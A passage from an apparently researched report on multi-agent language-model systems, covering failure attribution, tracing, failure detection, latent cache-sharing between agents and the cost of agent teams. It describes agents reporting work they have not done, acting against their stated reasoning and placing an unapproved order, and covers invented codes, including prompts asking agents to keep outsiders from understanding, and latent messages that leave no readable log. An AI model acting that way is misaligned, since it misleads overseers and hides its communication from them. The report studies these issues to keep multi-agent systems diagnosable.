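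Counting exact hits is a harsh test of the judges, because even the restarts often cannot distinguish the step with the largest loss from its neighbours. In simulated repeats, the full procedure recovered the exact step only 28% of the time. The judges' choice of steps with no measured loss is stronger evidence against them, though about 16 restarts on each side of a step could miss a small loss. A human annotator did little better, with no measured loss at 5 of the 10 labelled steps that the researchers tested.

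Shen and colleagues calculated that restarting the agent at a point chosen from the measured curve would raise its success rate on the affected tasks from 44% to 57%, but restarting where a judge saw the first mistake would lower it by 3 to 8 points. This is partly because judges would also interrupt runs that were going to succeed. The study covered coding agents working alone, so it does not measure how often judges are wrong about teams of agents.

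High benchmark scores can also come from clues that have nothing to do with understanding the failure. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined a text-game agent's runs after researchers had inserted errors into them. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 found the error 56% to 59% of the time. A simple classifier that looked at the words of each step in isolation found it every time.

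In these runs, the agent's written reasoning happened to stop at the inserted error. Small models trained on the benchmark's labels scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error. The three general-purpose judges had not relied on where the reasoning stopped. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 each lost at most 9 points with the same added text.

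Having a model read the trace is therefore a reasonable way to decide where to look first, but it does not establish the cause. A stronger model would face the same limit in the pump order, because the trace does not record how the third worker would have treated the missing rule.

### Rerunning the team

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that anyone who attributes a failure to part of an agent's history should test the claim by restoring the system to an earlier point, changing only that part, and letting the same agent continue.

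Several methods restore an earlier run in some form. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the agent redo its choice at one step many times and measures how much the outcomes change. But according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none of the existing methods comes with a reported measurement of how closely its restored runs match the original.

In their own experiment, which involved no language model, they saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and restored each one several times. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference. The final grades had matched even before this fix, so checking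 only outcomes would have missed the problem.

A developer may not be able to repeat a run exactly if the model runs on a provider's servers. Real tasks are also hard to repeat. Nobody can send a supplier the same order twenty times to see what happens, so the developer needs a realistic substitute for the supplier. Diagnosis can also take many reruns. Shen and colleagues used an average of 331 reruns per failed run, and could reconstruct only 74% of the runs they tried.

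*Who&When Pro* avoids some of this work by starting from successful runs. It replays the beginning of a run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), it keeps only the runs that the error causes to fail. This produced 12,326 failed runs with a known cause, far more than the original benchmark. However, the text-game runs that Xu and Gao examined come from this collection, so a known cause does not guarantee a fair test.

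The result of a rerun also depends on which model performs it. *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) compared repair points chosen from an agent's own reruns with points chosen from another model's. In one comparison in a simulated web shop, the agent's reward rose by 0.17 with points from its own reruns and by 0.10 with points from the other model's. A developer who replaces the third worker's model may therefore have to repeat the analysis.

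### What structured tracing records

All of these methods need a good record. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of how developers produce and analyse such records. In structured tracing, software records each operation, such as a model call or the use of a tool, in an entry called a span. Each span links to the operation that started it, so a developer can follow a result back through the agents that contributed to it.

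The systems in the survey differ in what they store. Possible contents include:

- the state and identity of the agents involved
- the inputs and results of each operation
- times, token use and cost
- any plan or reasoning that the agent wrote down
- what the agent had permission to do

For the pump order, a full trace would link the checkout to the lead agent's go-ahead, and the go-ahead to the price of 9,600 euros. It would also show the times, the amounts, the supplier's confirmation and the instruction from step 2. But no entry would show that the instruction left out the rule, because a trace records only operations, and an omission isn't one. A record of permissions would help more. If it showed that the third worker was not allowed to place orders over 10,000 euros, a simple search would find the violation.

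Wang, Sun and colleagues conclude that detailed logs may not provide enough evidence to explain a failure. A trace lets people reconstruct the steps the agents took and helps them choose which counterfactuals to test.

### Failures that raise no alarm

Someone has to notice a silent failure before anyone can investigate it. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested failure detectors on 660 runs by a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, acting as a customer-service agent for a simulated airline and shop. The agent succeeded in only 64 runs. Success was judged by the final state of the database, so a polite closing message did not count.

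Their detector records the model's internal numerical states before each action, calculates their average and spread over successful runs, and measures how far each step of a new run lies from that average. The step farthest from the average determines the run's score. The table shows how often each signal ranked a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

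| Signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Internal states of the model | 0.79 |
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Difference in wording from successful runs | 0.55 |
| Another model's opinion (Mistral 24B) | 0.43 |

Counting steps worked fairly well because failed runs tended to be longer. Detectors of repeated cycles did worse, since an agent can silently abandon a task without repeating any steps. The Mistral judge labeled 99% of the runs as failures, and its stated probabilities identified failures no better than chance. A stronger judge might do better, but none scored above 0.65 in a separate study, cited by Naagarajan and Streif, that tried five judges with five kinds of prompt on a newer version of the test.

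The best signal's score fell to 0.62 on failures with no tool errors. This signal also requires access to a model's internal states, which customers of a hosted model usually lack.

False alarms are a larger problem in practice, because most runs of a useful system succeed. Naagarajan and Streif set their detector to flag 10% of successful runs. If 5% of all runs fail, then in 1,000 runs it would catch about 32 of the 50 failures and raise 95 false alarms, so a quarter of its alerts would be real. If 1% fail, only 6% of the alerts would be real. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using the detector's scores to decide which runs people review first.

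When Naagarajan and Streif replayed the agent's actions in these 596 silent failures, they found that only 66 (11%) contained an action that put the goal out of reach. In the rest, the agent stopped while success was still possible. The share varied widely, reaching 87% for GPT-4.1 on a set of telecommunications tasks.

In their data, when an agent just stops, the step at which it gave up is by convention labelled decisive. Always picking the last step is therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs, without any reading of the logs. On Who&When, always picking the first step scores only 16% on short traces, and always picking the last scores 12% on long ones. An attribution score is hard to interpret unless readers know how such a rule scores on the same data.

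The unapproved pump order could go unnoticed despite both tracing and detection. Every tool call succeeded, the supplier confirmed the order, and the run looks much like an ordinary purchase. A detector that compares it with past successes may find nothing unusual, and a trace will contain all the evidence but won't flag it. A more dependable safeguard is to enforce the approval rule directly, by having the purchasing software refuse any order over 10,000 euros without a person's recorded approval.

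## Messages that people cannot read

The unapproved pump order was hard to explain even though the agents had written every message in plain English. In some teams, people cannot read the messages at all. Agents that have to be brief may make their messages unreadable by shortening words, inventing new ones or giving old ones new meanings. Designers may also use what researchers call latent communication, in which one model passes its internal numerical states directly to another instead of sending text.

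### Codes that agents invent

Language models start out with human language, unlike agents that learned their signals from scratch, such as those in CommNet. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models*, Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models would abandon human language to save words. They used a referential game, in which one agent describes a picture and another has to pick it out.

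The sender and receiver were vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Both saw the same ten images, in different orders. The sender described one, and the receiver chose the image that seemed to match, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. The images were flags, photographs or arrangements of simple geometric shapes. Carmeli and colleagues changed only the prompts, without training or rewarding the agents for using a code. Each result covers 300 rounds.

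When the prompt set only a length limit, agents mostly used ordinary words. OpenAI's GPT-4o often invented words when it had to describe an image in a single word, but almost never when it was allowed two or more. Under the one-word limit, 46% of its words for flags and 64% of its words for shapes were new. Some, such as "Surfdog" for a photograph, are easy to guess, while others, such as "Varok" for an arrangement of shapes, are not. Other agents do not necessarily understand invented words either. Pixtral, a smaller model, used new words for 75% of flags, but its receiver did no better than chance.

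Carmeli and colleagues then told the sender to invent a concise language for the ten images and share its dictionary with the receiver. When flag descriptions were about ten characters long, GPT-4o agents were right 89% of the time with their invented language and 79% with ordinary words. The invented language also did better on photographs, though not consistently on shapes. In one dictionary, "zorp" meant a matte cylinder, "plok" a small cube, and "snarp" the two close together. GPT-4o's dictionaries averaged 10.6 entries for ten images, so many of them were probably more like lists of names for those images than languages with wider uses.

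The researchers measured how well outsiders understood the invented words by giving the words to readers who did not have the dictionary. The table shows how often these readers picked the right flag.

| Reader | Five ordinary words | One word of the invented language |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 71% |
| Average of four models | 80% | 47% |
| 15 people | 85% | 43% |

The table overstates the effect of inventing words, because one column allows five words and the other only one. In a separate test with flags, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94% to 78% when the limit went from five words to one, with no instruction to invent a language. The tighter limit probably also explains part of the drop among people. GPT-4o still understood the invented words much better than people did, so a model might help people monitor such messages. Logging the dictionary would be simpler, since the sender wrote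 the definitions in English. When the prompt also asked the sender to keep outsiders from understanding, people and other models understood even less.

Messages that follow a fixed dictionary are easier to decode than messages whose meanings keep changing. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a hypothetical scenario in which agents managing an electricity grid keep adapting their signals to save bandwidth. Engineers would be unable to read the signals to diagnose a fault, and software that looks for unusual traffic would have no stable pattern to compare it with. Researchers have tried translating invented languages into English automatically, but the translations sometimes contain made-up details. Darius and colleagues did not measure how often such problems occur.

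Some evidence suggests that language models would drift towards codes if they were rewarded for efficiency. Carmeli and colleagues cite 2025 work by Vaduguru and colleagues, in which models playing repeated games formed efficient conventions when the researchers optimised for both success and low message cost. Business teams that pay per token also have a reason to shorten messages, though shortening an ordinary message does not by itself make it unreadable.

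### How one model passes its internal states to another

Latent communication uses numbers that a language model already calculates to produce text. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer outputs a new list, called a hidden state. The hidden state depends on the token and the text before it, so "order" has a different hidden state in "place the order" than in "in order to". After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary and picks one token, which is all that appears in the text.

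Each layer also needs information from earlier tokens. For every token, it calculates a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant this one is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. When a new token arrives, the layer calculates a query, compares it with all the keys so far, and adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match better:

result = Σ weight(query, keyⱼ) × valueⱼ

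The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recalculating them.

Suppose the second worker in the pump example has to pass its delivery dates to the third. In an ordinary team, it writes a message one token at a time, and the third worker's model then reads that message and calculates its own keys and values for it. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced a method called LatentMAS that skips both steps. Applied to the two workers, it would proceed as follows:

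1. The second worker's model reads its instructions and the delivery information, which fills its cache.
2. The software takes the last layer's hidden state and feeds it back in as the next input, so the model never picks a token. Hidden states do not look like normal inputs, so a fixed matrix W first converts each one: new input = hidden state × W.
3. The model repeats this for a set number of steps. Accuracy peaked at around 40 to 80 in the tests.
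4. The software copies the keys and values from every layer and places them in front of the third worker's own cache.
5. The third worker's model continues from there.

*KVMARK* (2026) explains that the receiving model can continue as if it had done the sender's calculations itself. Only the last agent in the team writes text.

This direct copying works only if both agents run on the same model, because another model's numbers would mean something different. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) links different models by training a small additional network, the fuser. Both models read the same question, and the fuser converts the first model's cache and merges it with the second's. The two language models stay unchanged. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) presents CacheFuse, which also works between different models but needs no training.

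Other methods send less. Some send only the hidden state of a single token, and the method in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache from just one layer.

### What latent communication saves

Most of the time saved comes from not writing a message. In one pairing of small models tested by Fu and colleagues, the sender took 1,312 milliseconds to write an 80-token analysis, whereas merging the caches took 90 milliseconds. Merging cut the whole exchange from 1,596 milliseconds to 445.

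A cache is much larger than the text it replaces, however, and moving it takes time. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of latent communication, gives the condition for a net gain:

time saved > set-up time + cache size ÷ bandwidth + conversion time + insertion time

If two agents share a chip, copying the cache takes little time. If they run on different servers, sending a 3-gigabyte cache over a connection that carries one gigabyte per second would take three seconds. Text would be faster if writing and reading the message took two seconds.

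The table gives the main published results. Each result compares one method with text in a separate set of experiments, so the rows cannot be used to rank the methods.

| Method | Models | Accuracy compared with text | Speed compared with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS, agents in a chain | Copies of one model | 2.8% higher | 4 times as fast |
| LatentMAS, specialists and a summariser | Copies of one model | 4.6% higher | 4.3 times as fast |
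| Cache-to-Cache | Two different small models | 3.1 to 5.4 points higher | 1.5 to 14.4 times as fast |
| CacheFuse | Two different models | Not compared here | Up to 12.2 times as fast to the first token |

The accuracy gains for LatentMAS look smaller in the detailed results. For the Qwen3 models, which make up most of the tests, the simple average gain over text across tasks and model sizes is about 1.5 percentage points when agents work in a chain and 0.8 when they work with a summariser. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a text team using an 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% and the latent team scored 56.7%, a difference of one problem.

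The speed gains are more convincing, but they depend on the comparison. On the same 30 problems, the text team took 2,808 seconds, the latent team 688, and a single agent 421. The latent team therefore avoided most of the extra time that the text team needed compared with a single agent. Cache-to-Cache's 14.4-fold speed-up came from a comparison with a text sender that often ignored its instructions and wrote very long messages.

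### What disappears from the log

When agents exchange caches, a log can still record who sent each one, when, and how large it was, but it no longer contains a readable message. In the original pump order, an investigator could find the third worker's report of 9,600 euros and notice that delivery and tax were missing. If the worker had passed on its cache instead, that figure might not appear anywhere. The developer could save the cache, but it would be a huge collection of numbers.

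Zou and colleagues offer a partial remedy called debug mode. Each agent also writes text from the same context in which it produces its latent states, but the next agent still receives only the cache. One test problem stated that a doll cost as much as three action figures and that a red car cost $4. An intermediate agent's debug text wrongly added the price of a car to that of the doll, and the agents answered $54 instead of $50. In a check of 100 problems, the debug text was correct for 77 of the 80 that the agents answered correctly and contained an error for 18 of the 20 that they got wrong.

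The text is a useful clue, but the model produces it by attempting the task again, not by translating the cache. If the task is hard for the model, it may fail both times for different reasons. Writing the text also takes time that latent communication is meant to save.

### Whether the cache carries a message at all

A team may do better after receiving a cache without using its contents. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* by giving the receiver a normal cache from a different question.

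The first test used facts that only the sender knew. The sender read four random pairings of made-up names and code words, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel", and the receiver had to identify the name that went with a given word. With LatentMAS and Qwen3-8B, the receiver was right in all 1,500 trials. With a cache made from unrelated pairings, it was right about a quarter of the time, as expected from guessing among four names. When it got a cache from another question, about 64% of its answers matched that question. The cache clearly carried information, and the receiver used it even when it was misleading.

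The result was very different on standard tests that the receiver could attempt alone. For Qwen3 models on mathematics, science and medical questions, using another question's cache changed accuracy by less than 2.8 percentage points, the margin that Cheng and colleagues took from the gain reported for LatentMAS. The receiver benefited from having a normal cache, but it hardly mattered which question the cache came from. On the medical questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, while replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4.

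Cache-to-Cache did worse on the private facts, where Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer of question-specific information. An experiment by Fu and colleagues also suggests that transfer between models is limited. Across four tests, a receiver trained alone averaged 41.5%, one that received a cache from a copy of itself averaged 46.4%, and one that received a cache from a different model averaged 48.0%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore did not depend on a different model's knowledge.

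An unreadable message may therefore have had no influence on the failure being investigated. An investigator can check this by swapping the cache and rerunning the receiver, much as with ordinary messages, but the rerun won't show what the message meant.

### The case against human language

In *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025), the central argument is that text is the wrong medium for machines that calculate with long lists of numbers. It runs roughly as follows:

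1. An agent has an internal state h, and writing a message converts this state into text.
2. Many different states can produce the same text, so the conversion loses information.
3. The receiver can only reconstruct an approximate state, ĥ.
4. Over many messages, the differences add up: total loss = Σ ‖h − ĥ‖².
5. The agents therefore drift apart in their plans and their understanding of the task.

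Zhou and colleagues add that training a model to predict the next token does not prepare it to keep a stable role or divide work with others. They think better prompts or memory would not remove this mismatch, so they want new models that exchange structured internal states and track which agent depends on which.

Liu quantifies the loss of information. Choosing one token conveys at most about 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state of 4,096 numbers has a raw capacity of more than 40,000 bits. The practical difference is smaller than this, because a message can have hundreds of tokens and much of what a hidden state holds may be irrelevant to the receiver.

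Step 5 is the weakest part of the argument. The formula measures how far the receiver is from the sender's complete internal state, but agents rarely need to match that state. The third worker needs a delivery date, a price and the approval rule, which all fit in one sentence. Losing the rest may do no harm, and Zhou and colleagues do not measure how much of the loss leads to failed tasks.

Internal states also don't always get through intact. In the test with private facts, Cheng and colleagues found that agents using Mistral-Nemo 12B succeeded 84% to 86% of the time with a cache. When the researchers put the facts into the receiver's prompt as text, it succeeded almost every time. They included the text version to check the test, not to compare the two media, but it shows that words were enough for this task.

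Zhou and colleagues also point out that agents sometimes report work they have not done. Switching from text to latent communication would not obviously solve this problem. An agent that wrongly treats a task as finished could pass on the same mistake in its internal state, and nobody could read the false claim and check it.

### What readability is worth

Even Zhou and colleagues accept that ordinary language has "irreplaceable advantages" for people who need to understand and debug a system. They leave open how to keep those advantages while agents exchange internal states.

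Liu concludes that latent communication makes most sense when the agents work closely together, the user does not need to see the message, the models are compatible, and speed is important. Text is better when people have to review the work or when agents from different organisations need to communicate. By that standard, two copies of a model comparing pump prices might exchange caches, while a request for approval or a message to a supplier's agent should be in words.

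Liu also recommends pairing the detailed internal states with a short readable statement. The system would then have to make sure that the two agree. Otherwise the text could give a price of 9,600 euros while the cache led the next agent to act on a different one. Liu cites an experiment in which checks of the text alone missed changes that someone had made to the cache.

Mixing text and internal states can also lower accuracy. Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B agents that reasoned in hidden states but passed on only the last 128 tokens of text. These agents solved 85.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 92.3% for agents that used ordinary text and 93.8% for agents that both reasoned and communicated in hidden states. The 128-token limit may explain much of the drop.

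Even when people can read an agent's messages, they cannot rely on them to explain why the agent acted. Agents in the MAST traces sometimes acted against their own stated reasoning. An agent may therefore give a sensible reason for choosing a supplier when something else determined the choice.

People can still check a text message and hold the team to its contents, which they cannot do with a cache. If the second worker writes that a supplier can deliver by 1 March, a person can call the supplier to check, whatever led the agent to write it. The person can also compare the message with the order.

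### Whether deployed systems use latent communication

There is no public evidence so far that any deployed team of agents uses latent communication. Liu's survey of research papers up to 15 July 2026 names no production system that does, and it treats real-world deployment as future work. A company could still be using the technique internally without having published anything about it.

One obstacle is that customers of a hosted model usually cannot access its internal states. Software updates can also cause trouble, because two versions of a model may produce caches of the same shape whose numbers mean different things.

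Software can also reuse a cache just to save computation. If several agents need to read the same long document, it can process the document once and share the resulting keys and values. If the agents still write their messages in ordinary text, this sharing doesn't make the log harder to read.

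## What coordination costs and when it pays

Latent communication appeals to developers partly because writing and reading messages takes time and money. Teams of agents also duplicate work, wait for their slowest members and have to decide who does what. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The extra expense can be worthwhile, but only if the team achieves more than a single agent would with similar resources.

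### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, an architecture and one of six benchmarks. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tools and task instructions stayed the same throughout. The architectures were:

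- **Single agent:** one agent works alone.
- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds and try to reach consensus.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent directs three workers in a hub for up to five rounds.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the workers, who can also exchange some messages directly.

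The table shows how the best and worst teams on each benchmark compared with the single agent. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| Finding information on websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
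| Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, but the standard deviation was 37.5 percentage points, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular team's result.

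### Why teams helped with finance and hurt planning

The planning benchmark asks agents to craft objects in Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team split this into three jobs. One agent researched the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another checked the inventory, which every agent could already see. The third did the crafting, which was the only necessary job of the three.

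In the financial example, a single agent searched for news about a merger, looked briefly at company filings, and then spent its remaining turns on one search after another. In the centralised team, one agent covered news and regulation, a second covered filings, and a third covered the effects on the company's operations. Each could research its topic in more depth without waiting for the others, and the lead agent then combined their findings.

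Kim and colleagues rate the two benchmarks as almost equally complex (0.407 and 0.419 on a scale from 0 to 1) and conclude that what matters is whether the parts of a task depend on one another. The examples support this, but the complexity scores add little support because they were calibrated partly on the teams' performance. By the same reasoning, a team of agents buying pumps could usefully search for suppliers in three countries at once, but would gain little from having one agent fill in the order form and another submit it.

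### How a team can have the same budget and 285% overhead

Kim and colleagues measure coordination overhead in turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team's turns − single agent's turns) ÷ single agent's turns × 100%

| Architecture | Success rate | Turns | Overhead | Efficiency | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0% | 0.466 | 1.0 |
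| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 58% | 0.234 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 263% | 0.132 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 285% | 0.120 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 515% | 0.074 | 5.1 |

An overhead of 285% is compatible with an equal budget because the researchers report matching reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. A centralised team spread these over 27.7 turns, or about 170 tokens per turn, while a single agent had about 670 per turn. According to the paper, this also explains the planning results, because agents that need most of their tokens to keep track of the task have few left for coordination.

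However, the matching was probably incomplete. Single agents and centralised teams had almost the same success rate, but single agents achieved 3.1 times as much success per 1,000 tokens. The centralised teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens in total, perhaps because messages did not count as reasoning. The paper also reports matching the maximum number of iterations, but its appendix lists limits of 10 for a single agent and 27 for a decentralised team (three agents, three rounds, three iterations each). The safest reading is that the teams had reasoning budgets similar to those of single agents but used more computation overall, which would have favoured them in the comparison.

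### When the extra cost is worth paying

The efficiency column in the table divides success by relative cost:

efficiency = success rate ÷ (team's turns ÷ single agent's turns)

The centralised team's efficiency is 0.463 ÷ 3.85 = 0.120. Even if the team solved every task, its efficiency would be only 1 ÷ 3.85 = 0.26, well below the single agent's 0.466. Any team that needs more than 2.15 times as many turns as the single agent is less efficient, even if it solves every task. Efficiency measures success per turn but leaves out the value of a solved task, so it isn't enough to determine whether a team is worthwhile.

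A break-even calculation includes that value. Let c be the cost of one single-agent run and V the value of a solved task. On financial analysis, the centralised team is the better choice if

0.631V − 3.85c > 0.349V − c

which gives V > 2.85c ÷ 0.282, or about 10c. The team therefore pays once a solved task is worth about ten single-agent runs. If a run costs one euro and a correct analysis is worth 50 euros, the choice is easy. If a wrong answer does damage, the cost of that damage counts towards V too.

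The calculation uses the average overhead across all six benchmarks, because the study does not report a separate figure for financial analysis. It also treats turns as a stand-in for money. Even so, it shows that the break-even value of a solved task depends heavily on the size of the improvement. For the decentralised team on office tasks, success rose by only 3.5 percentage points at 3.63 times the cost, so a solved task would have to be worth about 75 times the cost of a single-agent run. On the planning benchmark, no task value would justify using a team, because every kind of team did worse than the single agent.

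### Does a strong single agent make a team pointless?

Kim and colleagues' main rule is that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. For example, in their software tests, GPT-5 nano fixed 5% of the bugs alone and 25% to 35% in teams, while Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 70% alone and 30% to 55% in teams. Each figure comes from only 20 bugs, so the individual differences are uncertain.

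The rule is only approximate. Single agents scored below the threshold on command-line tasks, but centralised teams did 19.2% worse. Single agents scored well above it on office tasks, but decentralised teams did slightly better.

The statistical support is also weaker than the paper implies. Its regression has one term for the single agent's success rate and another for how that rate changes the effect of adding agents. The first term remains significant under both stricter checks (p = 0.004 and 0.018), but it mainly shows that performance is better on easier tasks. The second term expresses the rule, and it is not significant at the usual 0.05 level in either check (p = 0.105 and 0.084). In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

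Their full equation correctly predicted the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations on familiar benchmarks. It explained about 37% of the variation in success rates, but a simpler version that left out coordination and used only model capability, number of tools and number of agents explained 36%. When the researchers tested the equation on a web-search benchmark with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best with all three, but centralised or decentralised teams did best. The best teams still beat the single agents by 7% with GPT-5.2 and by about 40% with each Gemini model.

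### Whether a lead agent contains errors

Kim and colleagues used the tokens in traces to estimate error amplification, or how much extra work errors cause as they spread through a team. Independent teams scored 17.2 and centralised teams 4.4. They suggest that centralised teams scored lower because a lead agent catches mistakes before they reach the final answer.

Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, compared with 53.4% for single agents. They therefore failed 1.18 times as often, and the score of 17.2 is not a ratio of failure rates. In the regression, error amplification had no significant effect on success, either by itself (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). Its effect in combination with the single agent's success rate was significant (p = 0.022), and remained so when the researchers allowed for similarities within each benchmark.

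The regression could hardly have isolated the effect of amplification anyway. It used one value per architecture on every benchmark, so any other difference between independent and centralised teams could produce the same pattern. The measure is also hard to interpret, because it is defined by coordination failures between agents, yet the only teams whose agents never communicated scored highest. A lead agent that checks results probably catches some mistakes, but these figures do not establish how many.

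### Spending the same money on more attempts

The break-even calculation compared a team with one run of a single agent, but a developer could instead spend the team's budget on several runs. On financial analysis, four single-agent runs cost about as much as one centralised team. If the runs failed independently and someone could recognise a correct answer, at least one run would succeed 1 − 0.651⁴ = 82% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the team. This is an optimistic limit, because runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes.

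In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) checked the baselines that nine published studies, including the one by Kim and colleagues, used to evaluate their teams. Some compared the team with a single answer from a single model. A fairer test gives the single model several attempts too, and takes a majority vote. In one 2025 study, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five separate answers 74.7%. The debate's apparent gain therefore came from having five attempts, and the discussion lowered accuracy.

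In the studies that compared teams of agents with both a single answer and repeated answers, teams beat the single answer in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they no longer led against repeated answers. Against repeated answers or a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 points lower on average and did not come out ahead in 74% of comparisons. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies deliberately, and six of the nine were sceptical audits, so these averages do not describe the research as a whole.

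He also ran his own test with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. A three-round debate among five copies used 19,571 tokens per question and got 56.7% right. A vote among 16 separate answers used 13,982 tokens and got 58.1% right. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the vote used 29% fewer tokens. The debaters also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer for 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate answers.

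Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens, which exclude prompts and final answers. The questions required combining several facts. With 500 thinking tokens, single agents averaged 39.0%, debates 38.0% and chains of agents 37.6%. With 100 tokens, debates beat single agents by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela set this budget aside because it was too small for useful reasoning. At every larger budget, the single agent was either the best system or statistically tied with the best.

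They explain the result with a theorem about information. Let C be everything a single agent can read, M the message another agent writes from it, and Y the correct answer. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot reveal more about the answer than the text it came from. An ideal reader of the full text will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the summary.

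The theorem's weak point is its assumption of an ideal reader. Real models overlook facts in long or cluttered texts, and a good summary can make those facts easier to find. Tran and Kiela accept that teams may become competitive in such cases. The theorem also assumes that one agent can have everything in C, but when workers read different websites, their combined material may not fit in one context window.

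Even a budget of thinking tokens can be hard to enforce. Tran and Kiela found that single Gemini 2.5 agents stopped showing additional reasoning well before reaching the requested budget. Teams showed more reasoning under the same nominal budget because they made several calls.

### Equal-budget comparisons that teams won

Several comparisons from 2026 favour teams. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared teams with repeated answers on MMLU-Pro, using similar amounts of compute. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated answers, and mixture-of-agents, in which models combine the answers of other models, scored 2.7 points higher. But on the same exam with Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points lower than repeated answers using the same number of tokens. The outcome probably depends on the model and on how closely each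 study matched the compute used.

The most striking gains from coordination come from long tasks whose results can be checked automatically. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Qwen3.8-27B 12 hours each to improve solutions to problems such as speeding up chip code or writing formal proofs. A program scored every attempt, and only the best one counted. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks, by an average of 27% across all 12. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one.

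Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple model of picking the best of several results. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

expected best of N results = μ + σ × a(N)

where a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the expected best of 100 agents is 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1. Cooperation raised the average by more than the team lost through having fewer attempts. A single team of 100 would have only one attempt, and nothing to choose from if it went wrong. The model correctly predicted whether teams or independent agents would win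 on 9 of the 12 tasks.

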